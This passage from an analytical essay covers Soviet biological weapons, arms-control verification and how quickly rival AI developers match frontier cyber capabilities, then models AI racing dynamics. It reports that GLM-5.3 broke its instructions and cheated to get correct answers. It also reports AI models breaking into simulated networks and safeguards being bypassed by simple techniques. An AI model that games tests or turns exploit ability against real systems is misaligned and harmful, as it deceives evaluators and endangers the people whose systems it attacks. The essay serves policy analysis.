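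Yet only a few years earlier the Soviet military had considered closing the programme. Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, gives two likely reasons for its decline. Most senior officers thought nuclear weapons had made biological weapons redundant, much as Nixon's advisers did. Soviet biology was also backward, because Stalin and Khrushchev had supported Trofim Lysenko, an agronomist who rejected genetics, and had forbidden scientists to teach or apply it.

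Two men reversed this. Yuri Ovchinnikov, a gifted biochemist who advised the Politburo, the party's ruling committee, wanted money to catch up with Western biology. He reportedly said that the Central Committee would pay nothing for ten new drugs, "but offer one weapon and you'll get full support." He warned that the Americans would turn the new biology into weapons, which gave General Yefim Smirnov, who had run the military side since 1954, an answer to colleagues who thought his programme useless. Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, disliked thinking about military questions and left them to the defence ministry, where very few officials knew that the programme existed.

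This is close to Sagan's domestic politics model, but the evidence is biased. The relevant documents are still secret, and most of what Zilinskas knows comes from Biopreparat's civilian scientists, who weren't cleared to learn how the leadership decided. Even the story that Ovchinnikov asked for the programme in a memorandum comes from a man who never read it. People who worked for Ovchinnikov may well exaggerate his part and miss what the generals were thinking.

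The Soviet generals had some reason to worry. Soviet and Chinese troops had fought on their border in 1969, and the General Staff believed the United States was ahead in nuclear forces. But Leitenberg points out that the programme's delivery systems could not reach the American mainland outside Alaska, so the likely targets were in Europe and China. This made the programme a poor deterrent against the American biological attack its supporters warned of, though it might have been some use in a land war.

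### What Moscow believed about the Americans

Officers of the KGB, the Soviet security service, told scientists in the secret laboratories that the United States was still developing biological weapons and that the Soviet Union had to do the same. Some scientists found this crude, but others may have believed it. In August 1972 the Soviet health minister visited former American weapons buildings that were about to become cancer laboratories, and complained that the visit was superficial. Zilinskas thinks the heads of Soviet intelligence must have known that the American programme had ended, but they did not necessarily tell anyone else. Military intelligence often exaggerated American strength to help the generals win funds.

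The Americans made the suspicion worse. From 1965 the FBI and the US Army fed false information about chemical and biological research to Soviet intelligence. After Nixon's announcement, they used a double agent to tell Moscow that the United States was secretly continuing its offensive programme. Other parts of the government learned of this only in early 1971, and the messages had stopped by the middle of that year.

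Historians have not settled how much the false stories influenced the Soviet programme. Leitenberg and Zilinskas's long 2012 history suggests that they may have encouraged it, according to Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012). Two years later, Leitenberg told Congress that the stories had not affected the decision to violate the treaty. He relied on interviews with Soviet officials and scientists, and on the fact that Central Committee papers from 1986 to 1992 never mention the stories. Those papers begin about fifteen years after the decision, so the omission is weak evidence of what the leadership believed in 1971.

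The United States had disarmed, but it could not easily prove this to a government determined to doubt it. Anyone who saw an empty weapons building could suppose the work had moved to a university or a drug company.

### How the cheating came to light

In 1979 anthrax killed at least 66 people in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat, while American officials suspected an accident at a military laboratory. Outsiders had no right to inspect, so they argued about the cause for more than a decade. Meselson thought the Soviet explanation plausible in the 1980s, but after the Soviet collapse he led the team that traced the outbreak to the military site.

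The wider programme came to light because the director of one of its main laboratories defected to Britain in October 1989. In March 1990 the American and British governments asked Moscow to close the programme, and between May 1990 and July 1991 their leaders and officials raised it as many as fifteen times. Mikhail Gorbachev, the last Soviet leader, denied that it existed. According to Leitenberg, Politburo documents prove that he knew about it. The Politburo had been discussing the programme since 1986, when officials proposed destroying the stocks and keeping everything else.

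Under American pressure, Boris Yeltsin, Russia's first president, admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed and had continued until that March. He promised to end it and to dismiss the officers in charge, but left them in their posts. After more defections, Russia agreed in September 1992 to let the Americans and British visit its military laboratories. Russian negotiators then stalled until the talks ended in 1996. When Leitenberg testified in 2014, the three main military laboratories were still closed to outsiders, who could not tell whether the offensive work had ended. Biopreparat, the programme's civilian arm, had a better outcome. Many of its laboratories moved to legitimate work with American and European money, and apparently almost nothing spread from them to other countries.

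### Why the rivals chose differently, and why most states abstained

Washington and Moscow each had a nuclear arsenal, and officials on both sides had concluded that biological weapons added little to it. The two governments differed in who took part in the decision. In the United States, a scientist who opposed the weapons could organise a public petition and still reach the national security adviser. In the Soviet Union, the most influential scientist stood to gain from the programme, and secrecy kept most possible critics from hearing about it. Security probably mattered too, since Soviet leaders faced China as well as NATO and feared falling behind in a new science. Fear of American advances in biology could have justified a defensive programme, but it doesn't explain why Moscow needed standby weapons factories.

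The convention now has more than 180 members but still has no inspectors, and not all members comply. After the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq hid most of its biological programme from UN inspectors until Saddam's son-in-law defected. Defectors also exposed the Soviet programme. Other violators may have programmes that no defector has revealed, so any count of states without biological weapons programmes is partly guesswork.

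Still, most states probably do abstain, and the simplest explanation is that they have little use for the weapons. An epidemic could spread to the attacker's own troops and people, and the victim might retaliate with something worse. Many states gave up nothing when they joined the convention, which makes membership look more effective than it is. The same is true of the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

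The weapons also carry an old stigma. When the Soviet defence commissar boasted in 1938 that his country was "fully prepared" to use them in reply to an attack, the Kremlin treated the remark as a gross indiscretion. From 1949 until the late 1980s, Moscow falsely accused the United States of using biological weapons, most famously in the Korean War. This propaganda could work only if people around the world found the weapons repellent. The Soviet government pursued its programme despite the stigma, but had one more reason to hide it, and could not openly threaten anyone with weapons it was hiding.

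### Why arms control is rare

Inspectors might have caught the Soviet violation years earlier, but states often have good reason to refuse them. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that a state can always prove it is complying with an arms agreement by letting its rival look everywhere, but the rival would then also learn where to attack. They use this to explain why rivals don't agree to stop arming, even though both would gain from doing so, since they may otherwise spend heavily and end up with the same balance as before. The usual explanation is that each fears the other will cheat in secret.

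Suppose, with invented numbers, that a state gains 40 by cheating undetected and loses 60 if its rival catches it. It will comply if the chance of getting caught is above 40 per cent. The rival gains 30 by keeping the agreement, so it will attack if what its inspectors learn makes an attack worth more than 30.

| Inspections | Chance of catching cheating | Value of attacking, if few secrets are near the sites | Value of attacking, if many are |
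|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 5 | 5 |
| Declared sites only | 30% | 10 | 20 |
| Any site, with a day's notice | 50% | 20 | 40 |
| Any site, at any time | 90% | 45 | 70 |

Inspections with a day's notice work if few secrets are near the sites, because they deter cheating without making an attack worthwhile. If many secrets are nearby, no arrangement works, because any inspection strict enough to deter cheating would also make an attack worthwhile.

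Coe and Vaynman find this trade-off in three arms races that account for almost 40 per cent of the world's military spending over two centuries. Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships, which spies could see under construction, but not armies or air forces. Limits on those would have required inspections, which Britain refused partly because they would have revealed how few supplies it had. An attempt at Soviet-American limits failed in 1964, but the talks of the 1970s succeeded because satellites could by then count missiles without anyone's permission. When the two sides negotiated over smaller, mobile missiles in the 1980s, the United States first demanded inspections anywhere at any time, then realised that it could not accept them at its own plants. The two sides settled for narrower inspections, including a sensor that could recognise a banned missile leaving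 a factory without revealing the design of permitted ones.

In Iraq, Saddam had suspended his weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors, which American officials took as a sign that he was hiding weapons. Coe and Vaynman argue that he was protecting himself. The inspectors wanted to enter his palaces and question the office that guarded him, while the CIA was supporting attempts to overthrow him and had placed agents in earlier inspection teams. If they are right, refusing to admit inspectors is much weaker evidence of cheating than it seems. This also applies to Russia's closed laboratories, although Russia had already admitted to one illegal programme.

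The argument is convincing about why states refuse inspectors, but it goes too far in implying that rivals would always reach an agreement if inspection were safe. The model treats each state as a single actor that wants to save money, but Ovchinnikov and Smirnov wanted the money spent. Vaynman has since given domestic politics a larger role. According to New Books Network's *Jane Vaynman, "Enemies in Agreement"*, she argues in her 2026 book that uncertainty caused by a change of leader or social unrest can make arms control possible.

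Their article does not discuss the 1972 convention, but the example can show why biology is a hard case. Weapons work looks much like vaccine research. If each kind of inspection is therefore only half as likely to catch cheating, only inspection of any site at any time deters it, with a 45 per cent chance of detection. But such inspection makes an attack worthwhile even where few secrets are nearby. Stricter rules could also hinder medicine. Vaynman and Volpe (2023) observe in *Dual Use Deception* that states want to limit a technology's military uses without losing the civilian ones.

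The example also shows why a treaty without inspectors might satisfy most of its members. With a 5 per cent chance of getting caught, a state complies only if it would gain less than about 3 by cheating. A government that sees almost no use for biological weapons would gain that little. The United States could sign without inspections because it had already decided to disarm and relied on nuclear weapons for deterrence. The Soviet leaders put a higher value on cheating, and for years nobody could prove that they were doing it.

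### Collections of restraint

Biological weapons appear in larger collections of technologies that people could have pursued but didn't. The legal scholar Matthijs Maas describes many candidates in Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022). Some are delays, such as the centuries in which English investors avoided mechanised sawmills because they wrongly believed that Parliament had banned them. Others are weapons that governments considered and dropped, including radiological "death dust", nuclear-powered aircraft and a bomb 670,000 times as powerful as the one used on Hiroshima. The research group AI Impacts has studied "resisted technological temptations", technologies that people had strong incentives to pursue but largely held back from, including geoengineering and vaccine trials that deliberately infect volunteers.

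An obvious objection is that many of these technologies were unattractive. Abandoning a bomb too large to have a sensible target is little evidence that states can resist something they badly want. Maas replies that people tend to judge a project unattractive only after a government has dropped it. They then assume that it could never have worked, and that the government would otherwise have raced to build it. He grants that cost and doubtful prospects explain some cases, but finds that infighting, treaties, public pressure or fear of the risks explain others. He also thinks his list is too short, because abandoned projects leave few records.

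His reply is fair, but a list of abandoned technologies can't show how common restraint is without a count of the dangerous technologies that states went on to build. It would also help to exclude every case in which no state seriously wanted the technology. Biological weapons would stay on the list, because the Soviet Union spent heavily on them for two decades after the United States stopped.

The strength of the objection depends on the forecast. Even an unattractive technology that nobody built counts against the claim that technology happens because it is possible. But the American renunciation is weak evidence against the claim that states will acquire anything that offers a decisive advantage, because Nixon's advisers thought they were giving up very little. The Soviet experience suggests they were right, since as far as anyone knows, the Soviet Union gained no important advantage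 over the United States from twenty years of cheating.

Maas doubts that restraint would be as easy with AI. Past restraint was easier when development was long, uncertain and unprofitable until complete, when one institution controlled the work, or when the public disliked the technology. The American biological programme had most of these features. The army ran it, it sold nothing, and Nixon could close it without closing any hospital laboratories or drug companies. To stop a dangerous AI capability, a government might have to withdraw a product that millions of people were already paying for.

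## How quickly rival AI developers have caught up

Frontier developers are the few companies that train the most capable AI models of their time. They include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in the United States, and several Chinese companies follow close behind. When one developer builds a model with a dangerous ability, people in the industry tend to say that its rivals will have the same ability within months. The stronger version of this claim is that rivals will have it whatever anyone decides, as Denis Healey thought of countries able to build the bomb. This claim can be checked much sooner than Healey's, which took decades. The catch-up lag, the time between the first AI system to reach a given capability and the next developer's system to do so, was often less than a year in 2026.

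### Forecasts that can be scored

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find security flaws in software and write the code to exploit them. The company gave access to just over forty organisations so that they could fix their own systems first. Logan Graham, who led the Anthropic team that tests models for such dangers, expected other companies to release models with similar powers in six to eighteen months, according to Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026). Anthropic gave no date in its announcement, but warned that "it will not be long before such capabilities proliferate" (quoted in Lambert's *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, 2026).

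We can score Graham's forecast using a test from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). In a simulated company network called The Last Ones, a model must carry out a 32-step attack across about twenty machines. AISI estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, in April. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April, and Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reported in early May that it was the second to finish.

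OpenAI released its model sixteen days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Graham had forecast a lag of at least six months, although the same Axios article reported that OpenAI was already finalising a similar model. OpenAI can't have copied Mythos Preview in two weeks. The two companies had been developing similar models in parallel, so the short lag shows how evenly matched they were. It is weak evidence of how long a developer starting from behind, as the Soviet Union did in 1945, would take to catch up.

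AISI's own forecast was wrong in the same direction. It spent five months building a harder network, Zero Energy, with modern defences and no planted route for an attacker. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, AISI predicted that no model released in 2026 would break into it. On 1 December, AISI announced that GPT-6.2 Astra had broken in on all twelve attempts, and that the earlier GPT-6 Astra had succeeded in every run it finished.

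Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) gives several reasons why this does not prove that the models could break into a real company. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a misconfigured router gave the models a better starting position than intended. The router may also have made the forecast look worse than it was, though an older OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time.

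| Date in 2026 | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 7 April | Graham: rivals will release similar models in 6–18 months | Too late: GPT-5.5 came out after 16 days |
| 7 April | Anthropic: such capabilities will spread before long | No date to score |
| 4 June | Andrew Strait of AISI: open models may be only 5–7 months behind, which implies a match for Mythos Preview between September and November | About right or slightly late, if GLM-5.3 (August) counts as a match |
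| Before December | AISI: no model released in 2026 will solve Zero Energy | Wrong: two did |

Strait's forecast, reported by Figueiredo (2026) in *Cyber risks sharpen as open-source AI closes gap with frontier models*, concerned a different kind of rival. The forecasts about leading American companies gave dates that were too late, much as Washington's forecasts about the Soviet bomb did. In both cases the developers were already working hard on the technology.

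### Open-weight models and cyberattacks

OpenAI can refuse customers, monitor how they use GPT-5.5 and withdraw it. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its trained parameters, so anyone with enough hardware can run and alter it, and nobody can recall the copies. A dangerous ability therefore spreads much further when an open-weight model has it than when a second closed model does.

In July 2026 AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared two Chinese open-weight models with older closed ones. AISI gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks in skills such as cryptography and finding security flaws, and also tested the models on simulated networks. On the short tasks, Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. On The Last Ones, one of the simulated networks, it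 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025. AISI concluded that leading open-weight models trailed the frontier by four to seven months, compared with six to ten months for those released in the first nine months of 2025.

The other model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, did worse than this range suggests. It matched Opus 4.5 on the short tasks, a lag of five months. On The Last Ones it scored below Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been a leader in cyber skills, so it lagged the leaders there by more than seven months. AISI gives these network results less weight because it has only a few test networks.

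AISI also warned that its estimate supports no conclusion about abilities other than cyber skills, the only ones it tested. It added that the estimate can't be used to predict whether open-weight models will repeat the jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April, because both Chinese models were matching systems from before that jump.

The second warning matters a great deal for forecasts because a follower can fall further behind without slowing down. *Over eight months of progress in two* argues that Mythos Preview represented more than eight months of ordinary progress in the two months after Opus 4.6. If that is right, a follower that is four months behind Opus 4.6 and keeps improving at the ordinary pace would match Opus 4.6 in June 2026 and Mythos Preview eight months later, in February 2027. Its lag would have grown from four months to ten.

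For a few weeks this seemed to be happening. AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3, a new model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that it finished The Last Ones in one of ten attempts and reached step 17 on average, while the best American models averaged 28.5. The two agencies also tested it on ExploitBench, which contains 41 flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. Kimi K3 achieved the most serious kind of exploit on none of them, while the best American models did so on about 20.

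### Whether GLM-5.3 caught up

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August. It considered the model so good at hacking that it held back the weights for two weeks of safety testing, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). In late September, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) wrote for Anthropic in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that the models the company had warned about in April "have now arrived". Kumari (2026) reports in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* that in Anthropic's tests on ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 produced a complete exploit in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56. If this counts as catching up, the lag was a little under five months.

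GLM-5.3 seems to have roughly matched Mythos Preview at exploiting browser flaws, but may not have matched it in general. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) uses an index from the research group Epoch AI that combines many cyber tests. On that index, GLM-5.3 scores where closed models stood six to seven months before August, in January or February, which was before Mythos Preview. Irregular, a company that tests AI models, found that GLM-5.3 could carry out attacks with several stages, but that in other tests it broke its instructions and cheated to get correct answers, according to *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026). Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the comparison, because it sells closed models that compete with GLM-5.3.

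Even on the generous reading, Z.ai had caught up with Anthropic's April model, Mythos Preview, but not with the leaders. By July the best American models were already far ahead of Mythos Preview on ExploitBench, if the two sets of tests are comparable. The time others take to reach a given level matters most to someone worried about a particular dangerous ability, while a government worried about a rival's relative power cares more about the rival's distance from the leader. That distance can grow even if the rival quickly matches everything the leader has already achieved.

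The spread of the ability has also had milder effects than some people expected. In April the podcaster Rob Wiblin said it would be "an actual disaster" if Mythos Preview reached criminals or hostile states. Lambert, who writes about open models, argued some weeks after the release of GLM-5.3's weights that little had changed. By the end of October, after a wave of critical flaws and reported hacks, he was less comfortable with that view, though he still expected expensive disruption rather than collapse. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes a possible reason for his unease. With about $1,000 of computing, GLM-5.3 turned published fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before the fixes reached users.

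Anthropic's restriction on Mythos Preview did give defenders extra time. The organisations with early access found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software, according to Fasano and colleagues. Even a lag of a few months is useful if defenders get the model before attackers do.

### The lag in general ability

Epoch AI has also estimated how far open-weight models trail closed ones overall, using its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) found that since January the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, or eight points on the index. In October 2025 Epoch had put the lag at three months. On this measure the gap was widening slightly, while AISI found that the gap in cyber skills was narrowing.

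An open-weight model's lag can be estimated by finding when a closed model first reached its current score. Epoch AI's scores show how much the estimate depends on details. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 came out on 20 April 2026 with a score of 151.6. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 the previous November, so Kimi K2.6 was at least five months behind. Epoch compares the eight-point gap to the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart. Converting points to months at OpenAI's pace would therefore give a lag twice as long as Epoch's.

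The scores are also uncertain. Epoch's range for Kimi K2.6 runs from 148.4, below GPT-5's score, to 159.3, above GPT-5.5's. The errors for different models are probably correlated, so the lag is less uncertain than these ranges suggest. Even so, a change from three months to four is too small to mean much.

### How followers catch up

Frontier models require the processing power (compute) of thousands of advanced chips. Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, compare these chips to enrichment plants, because both are essential physical inputs that few countries can supply. The United States restricts exports of its best chips to China. Pukar Hamal, the head of a security company, told Axios (*China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate*, 2026) that China lacked the "bleeding-edge chips" and data to compete at the frontier.

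The chip controls may well have slowed Chinese developers, whose models have trailed American ones in CAISI's cyber comparisons since early 2025. But nobody can observe how the same companies would have done with all the chips they wanted, and some may have obtained restricted chips anyway. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that Michael Kratsios, the American president's science adviser, alleged that Moonshot had access to Nvidia's GB300 chips, which the controls cover. If he is right, Moonshot's Kimi K3 does not show what a Chinese company can do without restricted chips.

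Followers also need less compute than leaders did, because training methods improve. By Epoch's estimates, Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 with about a quarter of the compute that OpenAI used for GPT-4 three years earlier, and Kimi K2.5 scored 22 points higher. It came within two points of GPT-5, less than six months after that model's release, with about an eleventh of the compute, though Epoch marks its figure for GPT-5 as speculative. These estimates also leave out failed experiments, many of which a follower can skip once it knows what works. Improvements in training let more developers match an old capability, but the leaders use the same improvements to move ahead.

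Some of the better methods are public. Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017, and every follower has built on it. Keeping a method secret helps only until someone else thinks of it, as OpenAI's sixteen-day lag suggests. Published methods help developers with experienced staff most, because a paper leaves out much of the practical skill needed to use it, just as A. Q. Khan's drawings did for Libya. The leading Chinese companies have such staff, but many other organisations that could read the same papers do not.

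A follower can also train its model on a rival's answers, a technique called distillation. Kratsios accused Moonshot of doing this with Anthropic's Fable 5, a Mythos-class model with safeguards. Anthropic released it to the public on 9 June, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic releases its first Mythos model to the public*. Kimi K3 appeared five weeks later, so any copying from the public version must have been quick. The Decoder suggests that distillation could explain why Kimi K3 was strong in general but weak at hacking. Anthropic's safeguards block advanced requests for cyberattacks, so the answers a follower collected would include few examples of such attacks.

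That explanation is plausible but unproven. A developer can stop rivals from copying an ability by refusing to show it, but they can still train the same ability directly. Z.ai had GLM-5.3 practise finding flaws in controlled environments, and a month after Kimi K3, Z.ai had a much stronger hacking model.

Blocking all access to a model would limit distillation more. In June the US government barred foreigners from using Fable 5, and Anthropic suspended it worldwide. South China Morning Post's *How Anthropic's Fable 5 shutdown could help China's Zhipu GLM-5.2 gain ground* (2026) describes how customers who doubted that they could rely on American models then had a reason to try Chinese ones. The extra revenue and use could help the companies that the ban was meant to hold back.

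Theft could cut the lag almost to nothing. Soviet spies brought home thousands of pages on the bomb, but the Soviet Union still had to build reactors and plants. Someone who stole a model's weights would have the finished product and need only the chips to run it. However, the copy would soon be out of date, and the thief might not be able to build the next model. Thieves would also have little reason to admit what they had done, so the public record probably understates the role of theft.

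Open release does the most to spread an ability, because it helps people who could never have trained a frontier model. Open models can also be cheap to run. AISI estimated that an attempt at The Last Ones cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, against about $85 with Opus 4.6. Safeguards offer little protection, because users can remove them from a model they control. In Anthropic's simulated tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64 and 100 per cent of the time.

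### From a lag to a date

The simplest forecast adds the measured lag to the date when the first model appeared. For Mythos Preview, adding AISI's four to seven months to 7 April 2026 puts an open-weight match between early August and early November. GLM-5.3's weights came out in late August, inside that window. The older lag of six to ten months would have given October to February. For Zero Energy, announced on 1 December, a lag of four to seven months gives April to July 2027.

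This method assumes that the next step will be about as hard for followers as the last one was. A small model of compute shows what happens when it isn't. Suppose that a follower has a third of the compute it needs to match the leader's new model. Better methods cut the amount needed to a third each year, and the follower triples its own supply each year. The shortfall then shrinks ninefold a year, so a threefold shortfall disappears in six months. In general:

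*lag in years = log(compute needed ÷ compute available) ÷ log(yearly fall in need × yearly growth in supply)*

All the numbers below are invented and chosen to give round answers.

| Case | Needed ÷ available at the start | Yearly fall in need | Yearly growth in supply | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follower as above | 3 | 3 times | 3 times | 6 months |
| The new capability takes nine times as much compute | 27 | 3 times | 3 times | 18 months |
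| Export controls stop the follower's supply from growing | 3 | 3 times | None | 12 months |
| Both | 27 | 3 times | None | 36 months |
| Small group with a fixed budget | 243 | 3 times | None | 60 months |

If compute needs jump or controls tighten, a forecast based on the old lag will predict catch-up too early, by two and a half years in the worst case here. The follower still catches up in every row, because the model leaves out the possibility that the follower might decide to stop. Compute controls alone can only delay a developer that keeps trying while methods keep improving.

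Open release matters most for the small group in the last row. If the follower publishes its weights, the group gets the capability after six months instead of five years. If open release stopped, the follower would still catch up in six months, but the small group would have to wait, pay for supervised access or steal a copy. A forecast that "rivals" will soon have a capability can therefore be accurate for the follower but years too early for everyone else.

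### Who tries, and who publishes

A measured lag also doesn't show how many developers would try to catch up, because researchers compare the leader with the best follower they can find. AISI chose GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro because they were candidates for the strongest open-weight model, so its estimate leaves out developers that tried and fell further behind, and all those that never tried. Similarly, a study of how fast states built the bomb that looked only at the Soviet Union would help predict the progress of a similar state, but not the choices of a state like Sweden, which considered building a bomb and decided against it.

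AI developers currently need no reason beyond profit to try to catch up. General-purpose models earn money, and many of the skills that make a model good at fixing software also make it good at attacking software. Klyman and Piliero note that in 2023 companies built 51 notable AI models and governments built two. A state that wanted nuclear weapons had to give up other uses of the money, while an AI company may acquire a dangerous ability as a by-product of its commercial work. This is a good reason to expect more developers to catch up than states did with nuclear weapons. It is a weaker reason for abilities that customers don't want, such as designing a pathogen, because a developer could try to leave them out without losing many sales.

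Deciding whether to publish a model is separate from deciding to build it. Baptista and Chen report that Z.ai presented GLM-5.3's open release as a challenge to restricted models like Mythos Preview, and argued that smaller security teams should have advanced tools too. But Z.ai waited two weeks before that release, and other Chinese companies have made different choices. Epoch lists Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Plus, for example, as available only through the company's own service. An open-weight developer might stop publishing because it wanted to charge for access, feared liability, or was told to stop by its government.

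The spread of AI capabilities through open release is harder to stop than nuclear proliferation because a single developer can make a capability available to everyone who can run the model, whereas each new nuclear state adds only one country. Suppose that four developers can match a dangerous capability and that each independently has a 50 per cent chance of publishing the weights. The chance that at least one publishes is then 94 per cent. Each developer's chance would have to fall to about 16 per cent to bring the combined chance down to 50 per cent.

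But the developers of the strongest open-weight models in these comparisons may not decide independently. They are all Chinese, so the Chinese government alone could close much of this channel. The American government could add its own rule, but it has done little so far. The voluntary White House framework for checking models' cyber risks leaves out open models, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*.

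The lags were short in 2025 and 2026, when developers were racing with few legal limits on what they trained or published, though some paused for a few weeks. This is good evidence that, in those conditions, an able developer that is trying will match most new capabilities within a year. It is much weaker evidence about what would happen under strict controls. Similarly, projecting forward the rate at which states acquired the bomb before 1963 would have overestimated how many acquired it in the decades under the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

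## Whether AI rivals have to race

An AI developer that can catch up with its rivals does not necessarily have to try. People who think it must rely on an argument about security, much like the balance-of-power argument about nuclear weapons.

### The case for racing

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that AI that surpasses people would give whoever had it first a decisive military advantage, and that the United States should stay well ahead of China. He thought a comfortable lead would also help with safety, because the leader could slow down without being overtaken when the work became most dangerous.

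If a lead could be decisive, coming second might leave a state or company at the winner's mercy. Nobody can easily verify that a rival has stopped, because a data centre training a dangerous model looks much like one serving customers. A state or company that stops alone therefore gives up its position and gets nothing certain in return, so even one that would prefer everybody to stop has reason to carry on. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, yet both would be better off if neither raced. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) applied the term to the American companies, none of which could "afford to pull the brake alone".

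*The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, by Alberto, quotes President Trump as saying "whoever wins AI wins". Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, holds a weaker version of this view. He wants American companies to slow down, but not so much that China overtakes them.

### When racing is a mistake

In 2023 Katja Grace of AI Impacts replied to this argument in TIME. She wrote that one side in an ordinary arms race can always hope to get ahead and win, but the winner of an AI race may be the AI itself, in which case rushing could bring defeat. She compared AI development to a crowd standing on thin ice with riches on the far shore. Everyone could get across by stepping carefully, but anyone who sprints, thinking he can do it more carefully than his neighbour, may drown them all.

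Whether a selfish actor should sprint depends on how much safer it is to go slowly and how bad it would be to come second. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company values winning at 100 and a catastrophe at 0. If it goes slowly, it has a 30 per cent chance of finishing first, and there is a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe whoever wins. If it sprints, those chances rise to 60 and 40 per cent. If the company places no value on a rival's success, sprinting has an expected value of 36 and going slowly 27, so it should sprint. If it values a rival's success at 40, sprinting is worth about 46 and going slowly about 52. A company that would only be poorer if a rival won should therefore go slowly, but a state that expected to be conquered might still race.

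Grace later distinguished the claim that many groups are building AI very fast, which is certainly true, from the claim that speed is in their interest, which doesn't follow, though people often conflate the two. In *AI as a Trojan horse race*, on her blog worldspiritsockpuppet, she imagines cities hurrying to drag wooden horses through their own gates before their enemies can, without knowing whether the horses hold treasure or soldiers. The distinction between the two claims matters because people use the supposed race to justify imposing risks on others and not trying to negotiate, since they presume rivals will never stop.

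Her reply persuades only people who think the danger is large. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarises Fudenberg and Koh's model of two competing firms, in which a low risk of disaster keeps the firms racing indefinitely and a high risk rules that out. Much of the disagreement about whether rivals have to race is therefore about how dangerous the technology is.

In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) also dispute the claim that racing ahead gives developers more time for safety work. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do most of what people can.) They borrow a simple picture from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in which a developer is safe as long as it knows how to handle the most capable system it has built. When its systems are about to become too capable for its safety methods, it has to hold back. Competition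 makes holding back harder and leaves less time for safety research at each level of capability.

Aschenbrenner would reply that the leader can devote its lead to safety at the end of the race. That is possible, but the leader will have used up time getting ahead, and it has to be willing to stop at that point.

### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a short mathematical model of the trade-off between speed and safety. Each team has a capability, *c*, and chooses a level of safety, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Its score is *c − s*, because precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. That AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

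A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI works and 0 if there is a disaster. If another team's AI works, it gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. At an enmity of 0, a team does not care which team succeeds, and at 1, it finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Each team's capability is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and a maximum, *μ*. If *μ* is large, capability mostly decides the race, and if it is small, a team can win by taking fewer safety precautions.

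Take two teams with an enmity of 1 and a *μ* of 1, neither of which knows how capable anyone is, itself included. Suppose both start at a safety level of 0.9. If one team lowers its level by 0.01, its chance of winning rises by about 0.01. Winning instead of losing is worth 0.9 to it, so it gains about 0.009. It also adds 0.01 to the risk of disaster in the half of cases in which it would have won anyway, which costs 0.005. The cut is worth making, and the other team reasons in the same way. They stop only at 0.5, where the gain and the loss from a further cut are equal. Armstrong and his co-authors call this a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither team can do better by changing its own choice alone. In general the teams settle at

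*s = μ ÷ (e × number of teams)*

or at complete safety if this comes to more than 1.

The result is a 50 per cent chance of disaster, which leaves both teams worse off. If both had taken full precautions, each would have had an even chance of a success worth 1, for an expected value of 0.5. When both cut corners, each still has an even chance of winning, but the winner's AI has only an even chance of working, so the expected value falls to 0.25.

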